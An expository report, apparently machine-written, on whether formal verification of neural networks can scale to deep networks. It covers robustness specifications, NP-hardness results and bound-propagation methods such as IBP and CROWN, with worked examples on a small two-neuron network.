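# Can Formal Verification of Neural Networks Scale to Deep Networks, and Will More Computing Power Help?

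## What it means to prove something about a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure tunes these parameters until the function gives good answers on examples. Engineers use neural networks to label images, advise pilots and generate text. Formal verification of a neural network means proving that the trained function meets a stated requirement on every input in a given set, including inputs nobody has tried.

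The programs that search for these proofs, called verifiers, work well on small networks. According to *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026), current verifiers can handle networks with up to millions of parameters. The largest language models have many billions. Whether verifiers can scale to networks of that size, and whether more computing power would help, depends a good deal on what one asks them to prove.

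### Networks, specifications and counterexamples

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers, and a deep network has many of them. In the notation of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, layer *i* computes

z_i = σ(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i)

where z_0 is the input, W_i is a matrix of weights, b_i is a list of constants called biases, and σ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each entry. Each entry of z_i is the output of one neuron. Much of the research on verification concerns networks in which σ is the ReLU, max(0, x): it leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero.

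A ReLU neuron is active when its output is positive and inactive when its output is zero. As long as no neuron changes state, the network reduces to one linear formula. A ReLU network is therefore a piecewise linear function, and each piece covers a polyhedron, a region with flat sides (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025, *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*). The number of pieces makes verification difficult.

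A specification consists of a set X of allowed inputs and a condition P on the outputs. The verification problem is to decide whether

for all x in X, P(f(x)) holds.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) points out that, in practice, verifiers look for a counterexample to this statement, an x in X for which P(f(x)) fails. Finding one refutes the specification, and showing that none exists proves it.

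Researchers study local robustness more than any other specification. Take an image x₀ that the network classifies correctly as class *c*, and a perturbation radius ε. Let X contain every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε, and let P require that the score for *c* stay above the score for every other class. For colour images, ε is often 2/255 or 8/255, which is two or eight of the 255 brightness steps. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) also describes benchmarks with specifications unrelated to images, including limits on the error of a network that looks up database records and a requirement that a larger input never produce a smaller output.

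A proof covers X and P exactly as written. Rotating a photograph slightly can change many pixels by more than 8/255 without confusing any viewer, and local robustness does not cover such a rotation. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) listed defining sets of images that look alike to people as an open research direction.

### A network small enough to check by hand

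Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5

The network's answer is class A if y is positive and class B otherwise. At the point (1, 0), the hidden neurons output 1 and 0, so y = 1.5 and the answer is A. Does the answer stay A when each input changes by up to ε?

Start with ε = 0.4, so that x₁ lies between 0.6 and 1.4 and x₂ between −0.4 and 0.4. The quantity inside h₁ then ranges from 0.2 to 1.8. It never goes negative, so this neuron is stable and we can replace it by x₁ + x₂. The quantity inside h₂ ranges from −0.8 to 0.8. This neuron is unstable, and an exact proof has to treat two cases:

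- If h₂ is inactive, y = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5, which is at least 0.7 on the box.
- If h₂ is active, the x₁ terms cancel and y = 2x₂ + 1.5, which is also at least 0.7.

Both cases give a positive output, so the network is locally robust at this radius.

A quicker calculation skips the cases. Since h₁ is at least 0.2 and h₂ is at most 0.8, y is at least 0.2 − 0.8 + 0.5 = −0.1. This bound is correct but too weak to show whether y can be negative. It combines the minimum of h₁, which occurs at (0.6, −0.4), with the maximum of h₂, which occurs at (1.4, −0.4), although no single input produces both. This is a relaxation, a simpler description that includes everything the network can do and some things it cannot. Fast verifiers depend on relaxations, usually ones that give much tighter bounds than this.

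Now widen the box to ε = 1. Both neurons become unstable, and there are four cases.

| h₁ | h₂ | Formula for y | Lowest value in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 2x₂ + 1.5 | −0.5 |
| active | inactive | x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 | 0.5 |
| inactive | active | 1.5 − x₁ + x₂ | −0.5 |
| inactive | inactive | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The specification is false, and the corner (2, −1) is a counterexample, where h₁ = 1, h₂ = 2 and y = −0.5. The lowest output on the box is 1.5 − 2ε for every ε up to 1, so the network is robust at any radius below 0.75 but not above it.

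With *k* unstable neurons, there are up to 2^k combinations of states, so thirty unstable neurons allow about a billion. Verifiers can still finish because many combinations may be impossible and good bounds can settle large groups at once. But verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which roughly means that every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

### Soundness, completeness and two kinds of accuracy

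A sound verifier never reports a false specification as proved. A complete verifier, given enough time, always returns either a proof or a counterexample. The lazy calculation above is sound but incomplete, because at ε = 0.4 it can only return "unknown", although the specification holds. The case analysis is both sound and complete. Completeness guarantees less in practice, because real runs have a time limit, and Tjeng and colleagues note that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one. The complete verifier's advantage is that a longer limit lets it settle more questions.

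A verifier based on a sound algorithm can still give wrong results if the program has bugs. Troxell and colleagues built networks whose robustness they had established by mathematical argument and ran five leading verifiers on them. Several verifiers reported counterexamples that did not exist, mostly because of rounding, for instance when ε was 0.999 times the exact radius at which the network first fails. In a separate trial on networks known to be non-robust, they found an error in a popular verifier that made it report false specifications as proved. Its developers have since corrected the error. Many verification algorithms also treat the network as computing with exact real numbers, while the chip that runs it rounds at every step. This hardly matters for most inputs, but it can change the verdict for inputs close to the boundary between two classes.

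To evaluate a whole classifier, researchers check local robustness on a set of test images. Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves locally robust. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that the network still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly changes the input slightly in the direction that raises the network's error and moves it back whenever it leaves the allowed set. Attacks can miss inputs that the network misclassifies, and a sound verifier certifies only robust examples but may fail to certify some of them, so the true share of robust examples lies between certified and empirical robust accuracy.

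Tjeng and colleagues compared four measures of accuracy for one small classifier of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. The network classified 98.11% of the unaltered test images correctly. At ε = 0.1, its empirical robust accuracy under projected gradient descent was 95.89%. A complete verifier, which reached a definite answer for every image, found that the exact robust accuracy was 95.62%. The best earlier relaxation had certified only 94.18%.

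Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network. Ladner and colleagues recently tested a widened seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The network classified 85.37% of the images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 60.28% at ε = 2/255. The verifier ran out of time, at 1,000 seconds per image, on another 14.33%, so the true share of robust images could be anywhere from about 60% to about 75%.

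### Why testing cannot take the place of proof

When ε is 0.76, just beyond the radius at which the two-neuron network fails, the inputs it gets wrong fill about 0.4% of the box, in a thin strip along one edge. A tester who draws a hundred points at random will miss the strip almost two times in three and may conclude that the network is safe. An image has thousands of input dimensions instead of two, so random sampling covers almost none of its box.

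Attacks find failures far more effectively than random sampling, but they also miss some. In the MNIST experiment, the attack's estimate of the share of robust images was within 0.3 percentage points of the exact figure at the small radius of 0.1. For a network of the same architecture trained and tested at ε = 0.4, 60.78% of the images were still classified correctly under the attack, but only 51.02% were robust to every perturbation within that radius. Attacks have improved since 2017, but Tjeng and colleagues list several published defences that looked successful until someone designed an attack for them. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) still write in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that networks trained against attacks often fall short against stronger or adaptive ones.

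Testing is still useful. It takes little compute and works on networks of any size, and a counterexample found by an attack is as conclusive as one found by a verifier. But testing cannot prove that a property holds for every input the specification covers.

### Three meanings of "scale"

People who disagree about whether verification scales often mean different things by "scale", which can refer to the network, its input or the specification.

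In the competition that Ladner and colleagues report on, one benchmark uses VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Each network in ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions, has only 300 hidden neurons and 13,305 parameters, according to *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024).

**More input dimensions.** The specifications for the same VGG-16 network range from changes to a single pixel to changes in all 150,528 input values. With more free inputs, X can contain more linear pieces. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives an upper bound on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) pieces for a network with ℓ layers, at most n neurons in each hidden layer and d inputs. With three layers and 100 neurons per hidden layer, going from two inputs to five raises this bound from about 10⁸ to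 about 10²⁰. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) proves that for shallow networks, verification time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons if everything else, including the input dimension, stays fixed.

A local robustness proof covers only the inputs near one example, so a thousand proofs cover only the inputs near a thousand examples. The specifications for ACAS Xu are broader, covering whole ranges of aircraft positions and speeds. Although the networks are tiny, the first attempts to verify these specifications took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The cersyve benchmark goes further by requiring a safety condition to hold everywhere in the bounded state space of a control system, but its systems have only two to six dimensions. Nobody has a comparable specification for all photographs, because no one can write down which arrays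 of pixels are photographs of a cat.

Progress in one of these senses doesn't necessarily carry over to another. For example, a proof about one pixel of an image fed to VGG-16 shows that verification can handle a network with many parameters, but it shows very little about how the classifier behaves in use.

### Why parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty

Tjeng and colleagues published timings that make the point well. All of the networks below classify MNIST digits, and ε is 0.1 throughout.

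| Network and training | ReLU neurons | Unstable, on average | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, trained with provable bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, trained against attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional, trained with provable bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| One hidden layer, trained with a different provable bound | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

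Two networks with identical architecture differ almost fortyfold in verification time, and the network with 500 neurons takes longer than the one with 48,064. A neuron that stays active or stays inactive over the whole of X adds no cases, and more than 99% of the neurons in the large network are like this. The number of unstable neurons predicts verification time better than the total number of neurons does, but still imperfectly, as the last row shows. For the network in that row, the verifier could not rule out any of the nine wrong digits in advance, whereas for the small network trained against attacks it could rule out about three on average.

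Troxell and colleagues therefore use five quantities to describe how hard a verification problem is: the fraction of unstable neurons, the margin by which the correct class wins, how loose simple interval bounds are, how much the network's local linear behaviour varies inside X, and how many input directions affect the margin. These quantities interact. For example, the fraction of unstable neurons had little effect on timeouts when only a few input directions affected the margin.

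They also show how to build a network of any size that is easy to verify. If an input x lies between α and β, the expression t + max(0, α − x) + max(0, x − β) always equals the constant t. A first layer that applies this to every input maps all allowed inputs to a single point, so the rest of the network receives a constant, however large it is. Four of the five verifiers proved all the test cases of this kind in under six seconds on average, and the fifth did not support the format.

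Ordinary training does not produce such networks, so the construction is weak evidence of how hard real large networks are to verify. Size still makes them harder to verify, because loose bounds get looser with each layer and leave more neurons classified as unstable. Larger networks also need more memory just to store their weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons take up about 4 gigabytes before verification begins.

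### What could settle the question

Whether verification can reach deep networks is thus partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one. Complexity theory can establish that every efficient method fails on some networks, but it describes worst cases, and the networks that people train may be easier to verify. Competitions record what verifiers achieve on common hardware, but the benchmarks come from volunteers, who often shrink a network until the tools can handle it. For example, they kept only two or three layers in the competition's vision transformers, which are related to the networks behind language models. Experiments in certified training, which rewards a network for having provable bounds, test whether networks can be made easier to verify and how much accuracy this loses. Data on hardware and solvers show how quickly a fixed problem becomes easier to solve, which helps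 only if the problem does not grow faster. There are hardly any direct results for the most advanced systems, so researchers have to argue from smaller networks and from the difficulty of writing the specification at all.

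## Why exact verification is hard in the worst case

Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the best method's running time grows with the size of the problem. If the time grows like n² or n³, where n is the length of the problem's description, the method runs in polynomial time and the problem counts as tractable. Exponential time grows much faster. If each extra unstable neuron doubled the work, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more unstable neurons in the same time.

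### What NP-completeness means

The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short justification that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is a puzzle called 3-SAT. It consists of a list of clauses, such as

(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D),

where each clause joins three literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Checking a proposed choice is quick, but finding one seems to be much harder. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ choices, or about 10³⁰.

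A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can translate every other problem in NP into it in polynomial time. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give fast methods for all of them. Few theorists expect such a method to exist, but the conjecture that none does, P ≠ NP, is unproved. Since 3-SAT is NP-complete, translating it into another problem in polynomial time shows that the other problem is at least as hard.

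Deciding whether a neural network violates a specification is in NP, because a counterexample is a short proof of the violation. Deciding whether the specification holds is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete, and a true specification may have no short proof. If NP and coNP differ, as most theorists believe, then in any proof system the shortest proofs of some true specifications grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the network. Even a verifier that always guessed the right next step could not write such proofs quickly.

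### The first proof and its repair

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented one of the first complete verifiers for ReLU networks and argued in an appendix that the problem it solves is NP-complete. In their translation from logic to neurons, 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and the negation of x is 1 − x. For a clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

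which is 1 if at least one literal is 1 and 0 if all three are 0. Adding up the results for m clauses gives m exactly when every clause is true. To decide whether the output can reach m, a verifier has to solve the puzzle.

The trouble is that a network accepts any real number as input, not just 0 and 1. Set every variable to 1/2, and the literals in each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true and every formula looks satisfiable. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs with extra neurons that compute

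max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

for a tiny ε, and they required the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that this check excludes nothing. At x = 1/2 both terms are zero, so the input passes, and so does every other value between 0 and 1. They replaced the check with

max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

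Sälzer and Lange also found a gap in the other half of the argument, which has to show that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing a counterexample and running the network on it. But a counterexample is a list of real numbers, and they did not rule out that writing it down could take an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is active or inactive. Once those states are fixed, only linear inequalities remain, and linear programming solves them in polynomial time.

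Sälzer and Lange never doubted the result itself, and in repairing its proof they also showed that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs and purely linear neurons the network has. A stable ReLU neuron behaves like a linear one, so the difficulty comes from the unstable neurons.

### One clause as four neurons

A newer construction shows more directly how a network can contain a logic puzzle. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives each variable one input between 0 and 1 and each clause four neurons. Write ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ for the values of the clause's literals, each of which is either x or 1 − x for some input x. Three of the neurons compute max(0, ℓ − 1/2), one for each literal. The fourth, the overflow neuron, computes

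max(0, (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃)/3 − 1/3).

The clause contributes two thirds of the sum of the three literal neurons, minus the overflow neuron, to the network's output.

| Literal values | Literal neurons | Two thirds of their sum | Overflow neuron | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1/2, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
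| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |

A false clause contributes nothing, and a true clause contributes 1/3 however many of its literals are true, because the overflow neuron cancels the excess. The last row shows that the input that broke the 2017 construction now lowers the output.

This holds for fractional inputs in general. Let δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ be the distances from each literal's value to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. A little algebra turns the contribution of a clause into

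(1/3) × [min(1, ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃) − (δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃)].

Now round every input to the nearer of 0 and 1. If the clause is true after rounding, it contributes 1/3, which is the most it ever can. If it is false after rounding, all three literals were closer to 0, so each δ equals its ℓ. The contribution before rounding was then zero or negative, and afterwards it is zero. Rounding never lowers the contribution of any clause, so some input made up entirely of zeros and ones gives the highest output. For a formula with m clauses, that maximum is

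(m − u)/3,

where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false.

Maximizing the network's output therefore solves the puzzle. The specification "the output never exceeds (m − 1)/3" is false if the formula is satisfiable, because the output then reaches m/3, and true otherwise. For example, three variables allow eight different clauses, one for each pattern of negations, and every assignment makes exactly one of them false. The network for the formula containing all eight has 32 neurons and a maximum output of 7/3, so the specification holds.

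Soltanalian also built the networks for 18 random formulas and maximized them with an optimizer. The results matched the formula to within 10⁻¹⁴. Those networks had at most 188 neurons. A formula with 4,000 clauses would need 16,000 neurons, about a third as many as the large digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues verified. If a verifier could reliably handle every network of this kind in polynomial time, P would equal NP.

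### Restrictions that do not help

This difficulty does not require an unusual architecture. Soltanalian's networks have a single hidden layer, so depth is not necessary. Sälzer and Lange had already proved NP-completeness for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They proved separately that the problem stays hard when all weights and biases are limited to three values (one negative number, zero and one positive number). They concluded that practical networks easily meet the conditions for hardness.

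Both of those constructions use a wide layer, with neurons for every clause. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied deep but very narrow networks. With one neuron per layer, verification takes polynomial time, because the function only rises or only falls and has few linear pieces. With four neurons per layer, it is NP-complete, even if the network has a single input between 0 and 1. For such inputs, the complexity at widths 2 and 3 is still an open question.

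A single number can encode a whole assignment, with one digit for each variable. Bournez and colleagues use base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false, true" becomes 0.131 in base 4, or 29/64. Ordinary binary digits would not work because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, and the output of a ReLU network cannot jump. In the base-4 code, numbers that begin with 1 lie below 1/2 and numbers that begin with 3 lie at or above 3/4, so the network's output can change gradually between them. Successive layers extract the digits and evaluate the clauses.

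Most numbers between 0 and 1 are not valid codes, and the network must not accept any of them as a solution. A block two neurons wide, applied once for each of the n variables, produces an error signal that is zero only very close to the 2ⁿ valid codes. An extra neuron in each layer carries this signal to the end of the network, which brings the width to four. Width here corresponds to the number of values a program keeps in memory, and depth to the number of steps it runs.

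Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, took that comparison further by feeding the output of a width-4 network back in as its next input. This happens whenever engineers want to know what a neural controller will do over many time steps. The difficulty depends on how many steps the question covers:

- If the limit on the number of steps counts towards the size of the problem, the problem is NP-complete.
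- If the limit is a number in ordinary digits, a short question can cover billions of steps. The problem is then complete for a larger class, NEXP, and provably has no polynomial-time method, whether or not P equals NP.
- With no limit, the problem is undecidable, because a width-4 network applied repeatedly can simulate any computer program. No verifier can answer every such question, however long it runs.

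Verification is also hard when a smooth function replaces the ReLU. The same paper proves that the problem is NP-complete at width 6 for tanh, the sigmoid, GELU and other common choices, even when the verifier may be wrong about outputs within a small tolerance of the limit.

### Random noise on the weights

Perhaps the hard networks depend on exact coincidences among their weights, which would never survive a noisy training process. The simplex method for linear programming offers a precedent. It takes exponential time on some carefully built problems, but Spielman and Teng used an approach called smoothed analysis to show that slight random changes to the numbers make it fast on average.

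Soltanalian proved that the same approach fails for verification, assuming that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomized algorithms solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. This assumption is standard, though somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. In the theorem, an adversary chooses a network, and then every weight and bias receives independent Gaussian noise. No sound and complete verifier has an expected running time polynomial in the network's size, the precision of its numbers and the inverse of the noise level for every network the adversary might choose. This is already true when the noise has a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, and the original weights lie between −1 and 1.

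The proof relies on Håstad's 2001 result that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. For a formula with m clauses, the maximum output of the four-neuron construction is m/3 in the satisfiable case and at most 0.3m in the other. A threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of m/60, or about 0.017m, on each side. Noise on all the weights together shifts the output by at most about 0.009m on average. The margin and the bound on the average shift both grow in proportion to m, so the margin stays larger in networks of every size. The chance that noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is below 0.04% for 64 clauses.

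The theorem shows that adding noise does not make verification easy in every case, but verifying trained networks may still be feasible. The noise is small and the adversary still chooses the starting point, so the theorem does not imply that typical networks are hard to verify. Soltanalian makes the same reservation.

### The cost of depth and input dimension

Verification might still be manageable for a network with few inputs and few layers. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* describes a simple algorithm that lists every linear piece of the network and solves a linear program on each. The n neurons of the first hidden layer cut a d-dimensional input space into at most about n^d regions, and the next layer can cut each of these into about n^d smaller ones. Repeating this for every hidden layer gives the bound mentioned earlier, n^((ℓ−1)d) pieces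 for a network with ℓ layers, counting the output layer. The running time is that number times a polynomial in the size of the problem.

The following table gives this count for networks with 50 neurons in each hidden layer, leaving out constant and polynomial factors.

| Hidden layers | 1 input | 2 inputs | 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ℓ = 2) | 50 | 2,500 | 3 × 10⁸ |
| 2 (ℓ = 3) | 2,500 | 6 × 10⁶ | 10¹⁷ |
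| 6 (ℓ = 7) | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²⁰ | 9 × 10⁵⁰ |

The formula's exponent multiplies depth by input dimension. For images, the formula is useless as an estimate. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. With that many inputs and a single hidden layer of 50 neurons, the formula gives about 10¹³³², but 50 neurons have only 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations of states.

A much better algorithm that works for all networks is unlikely. The same paper proves that listing the pieces is essentially optimal under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables in the worst case. The exponent in the running time must grow at least in proportion to the input dimension when the depth is fixed, and at least in proportion to the depth when the input dimension is fixed. A better method could still reduce the exponent by a constant factor. For n = 50, halving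 an exponent of 30 would reduce the number of steps from about 10⁵¹ to about 3 × 10²⁵.

The lower bound comes from a problem about graphs. Each point in a graph has one of k colours, and the task is to find k points, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other. The proof translates this problem into a network with one hidden layer and only k inputs, one for each colour, where the value of each input selects a point of that colour. The points have numeric labels whose pairwise sums are all different, so the sum of two inputs identifies a pair of points, and the network can check whether an edge connects them. The network's maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the required group exists and at least 1 less if it does not. With three colours, a verifier therefore has to distinguish a maximum of 6 from a maximum of 5 or less.

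### Approximate answers

Even approximating a network's robustness radius, the size of the smallest input change that alters its answer, can be hard. A guaranteed lower bound within a factor of two would often be enough for a user. But Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of about ln n of the true radius, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9, so any such method will certify less than roughly a ninth of the true radius on some large networks. The theorem measures a change by adding up the changes to all inputs (the ℓ₁ distance), whereas local robustness usually uses the largest single change.

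A network's maximum output is even harder to approximate. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* shows that estimating it to within any multiplicative factor, even a million, is NP-hard. Such an estimate is zero exactly when the true maximum is zero, so computing it would determine whether the output can ever be positive, which is itself an NP-hard problem.

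These results apply to every verifier that relies on fast relaxations, because such a verifier runs in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, its bounds must be very loose on some networks, however well it is engineered. The paper by Weng and colleagues that proved the logarithmic limit also introduced two fast methods. On small digit classifiers, these methods certified radii within a factor of two or three of the exact values and ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. The comparison measured perturbations by the largest change to any single input, so it doesn't contradict the theorem, but it suggests that trained networks can be much easier to certify than the worst case.

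### From the hardest networks to trained ones

The hard networks in these proofs are constructed to encode logic puzzles and graph problems, rather than trained. The theorems also describe how worst-case running time grows across a family of networks, so they do not give the running time for any particular one. A network with 300 neurons could belong to a family for which verification is NP-complete and still be easy to verify.

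Each neural network in ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need more than 10⁷³ years. The bound based on linear pieces is lower, at about 10⁵¹, but checking that many is also infeasible. Yet *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that verifiers answered many questions about these networks within seconds. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues gave verifiers an average of 116 seconds for each of the 186 ACAS Xu questions.

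Verifiers can usually avoid checking every combination of neuron states because fixing the state of one neuron often fixes many others. Katz and colleagues noticed that after Reluplex had split on about 10% of the neurons, the bounds it derived often fixed the state of all the rest. One of its longer proofs took 548,496 splits, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰. Katz and colleagues compared this behavior with that of solvers for logical formulas, which often perform reasonably well in practice even though their problem is NP-complete.

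Training can also produce networks that are easier to verify, as Tjeng and colleagues' timings showed. Their easiest network still had 121 unstable neurons, which have about 3 × 10³⁶ on/off combinations, but the verifier needed only seconds per image. No theorem in this area rules out a training method that reliably produces large, accurate networks that are this easy to verify.

The theorems show that restricting only the network's shape, for example to one hidden layer or to at most four neurons per layer, cannot guarantee fast verification. Such a guarantee would have to come from the values of the weights or from the specification. Sälzer and Lange think it unlikely that anyone will find a broad, practically useful class of networks and specifications for which exact verification always takes polynomial time.

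The ACAS Xu results also don't rule out exponential growth on trained networks. Suppose the work doubled with every 50 additional unstable neurons instead of with every one. A network with 1,000 unstable neurons would then take about a million times as long as one with very few, which a fast verifier might manage. With 10,000 unstable neurons, the factor would be about 10⁶⁰. The theorems above are compatible with this rate of growth on trained networks, and with much slower or faster rates. Only experiments on networks of increasing size can show which rate is closer to the truth.

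## Fast bounds and the precision they lose

Unless P = NP, a sound verifier that always finishes in polynomial time must return "unknown" for some true specifications. Engineers still use such verifiers because they are good enough on many networks. These fast methods compute provable lower and upper bounds on the network's outputs over the entire input set, without splitting the problem into cases. Proving local robustness requires a positive lower bound on the margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival.

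### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), keeps two numbers for each neuron, a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Take a linear layer with weights W and biases b. Write W⁺ for W with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ for W with its positive entries set to zero. The layer's outputs then lie between

W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

because a positive weight gives its smallest contribution at the lower limit and a negative weight at the upper limit. For a ReLU, one applies max(0, ·) to both limits. In terms of the interval's midpoint c and half-width r, the linear step turns c into Wc + b and r into |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights.

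For a single linear layer on a box of inputs, each of these limits is exact. Errors appear when a later layer combines neurons that depend on the same inputs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example, with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1:

y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂, z = y₁ + y₂.

Both y₁ and y₂ range over [−2, 2], so IBP returns [−4, 4] for z. The true range is only [−2, 2], because x₂ cancels and z equals 2x₁. To reach 4, z would need y₁ and y₂ to equal 2 at the same input, but y₁ equals 2 only at (1, 1) and y₂ only at (1, −1).

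The excess multiplies from layer to layer. If ten layers in a row apply the same two formulas, with no ReLU between them, the true range of each output is [−32, 32], but IBP returns [−1024, 1024]. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the width of IBP's intervals grows like ρᵏ over k layers, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of |W|. In the example, ρ is 2, while the true width grows by a factor of only about 1.4 per layer. The excess is worse in wide layers, because when a neuron adds up n contributions of random sign, most of them cancel, and IBP does not account for this cancellation. For random weights and no ReLUs, a rough calculation shows that each additional layer loosens the bounds by a factor of about √n, or 16 for a layer of 256 neurons.

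Vorobyov and Ilyushin also measured this effect when they split a tighter method across two graphics processors and used IBP for some of the hidden-neuron bounds to limit communication. They tested digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer. With two layers, using IBP changed the results only by rounding error. The lower bound on an output was off by as much as 5.64 with four layers and 792 with six. Each result comes from a single network, and the deeper networks also used IBP in more places, so the results show only how fast the error can grow.

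### Linear bounds and the backward pass

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how neurons depend on the input. In the example above, it substitutes the formulas for y₁ and y₂ into z, gets 2x₁, and returns the exact range. Linear layers therefore cost no precision, and only unstable ReLU neurons need a relaxation. If the input v of such a neuron lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

λv ≤ max(0, v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l)

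for any slope λ between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through the origin.

CROWN, which *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced, uses these lines in a backward pass. It begins with the output as a linear function of the last hidden layer. To get a lower bound, it replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient by its lower line and each neuron that has a negative coefficient by its upper line. The result is a linear function of the layer before, and the procedure repeats until only the network's inputs remain. If the final function is a·x + d, its minimum over a box of radius ε around x₀ is

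a·x₀ + d − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …).

The two-neuron network from the beginning of this report shows the gain. Its output is y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5, and at ε = 0.4 the neuron h₁ is stable and equals x₁ + x₂. The input of h₂, x₁ − x₂ − 1, ranges from −0.8 to 0.8, so its upper line is 0.5(x₁ − x₂ − 1) + 0.4. Since h₂ has a negative coefficient, CROWN substitutes this line:

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂ − 1) − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.6.

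The minimum over the box is 0.3. That is positive, so CROWN proves robustness without looking at any cases, where intervals gave −0.1.

The lines depend on l and u, so the method first computes bounds on every hidden neuron by running a backward pass from each layer in turn. CROWN then uses l and u to choose the λ that leaves the smaller gap between the lower line and the ReLU. An older method, Fast-Lin, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, which makes it a special case of CROWN. DeepPoly, which another group developed separately, is mathematically identical to CROWN.

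Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a program can search for the best slopes. α-CROWN, from *Fast and Complete* (2020), does this by adjusting the slope of every unstable neuron with gradient ascent, the same kind of procedure that trains networks. The program can stop searching at any time and still have a sound bound. The table shows what each method proves about the lowest output of the two-neuron network.

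| ε | IBP | CROWN | Best possible slopes | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

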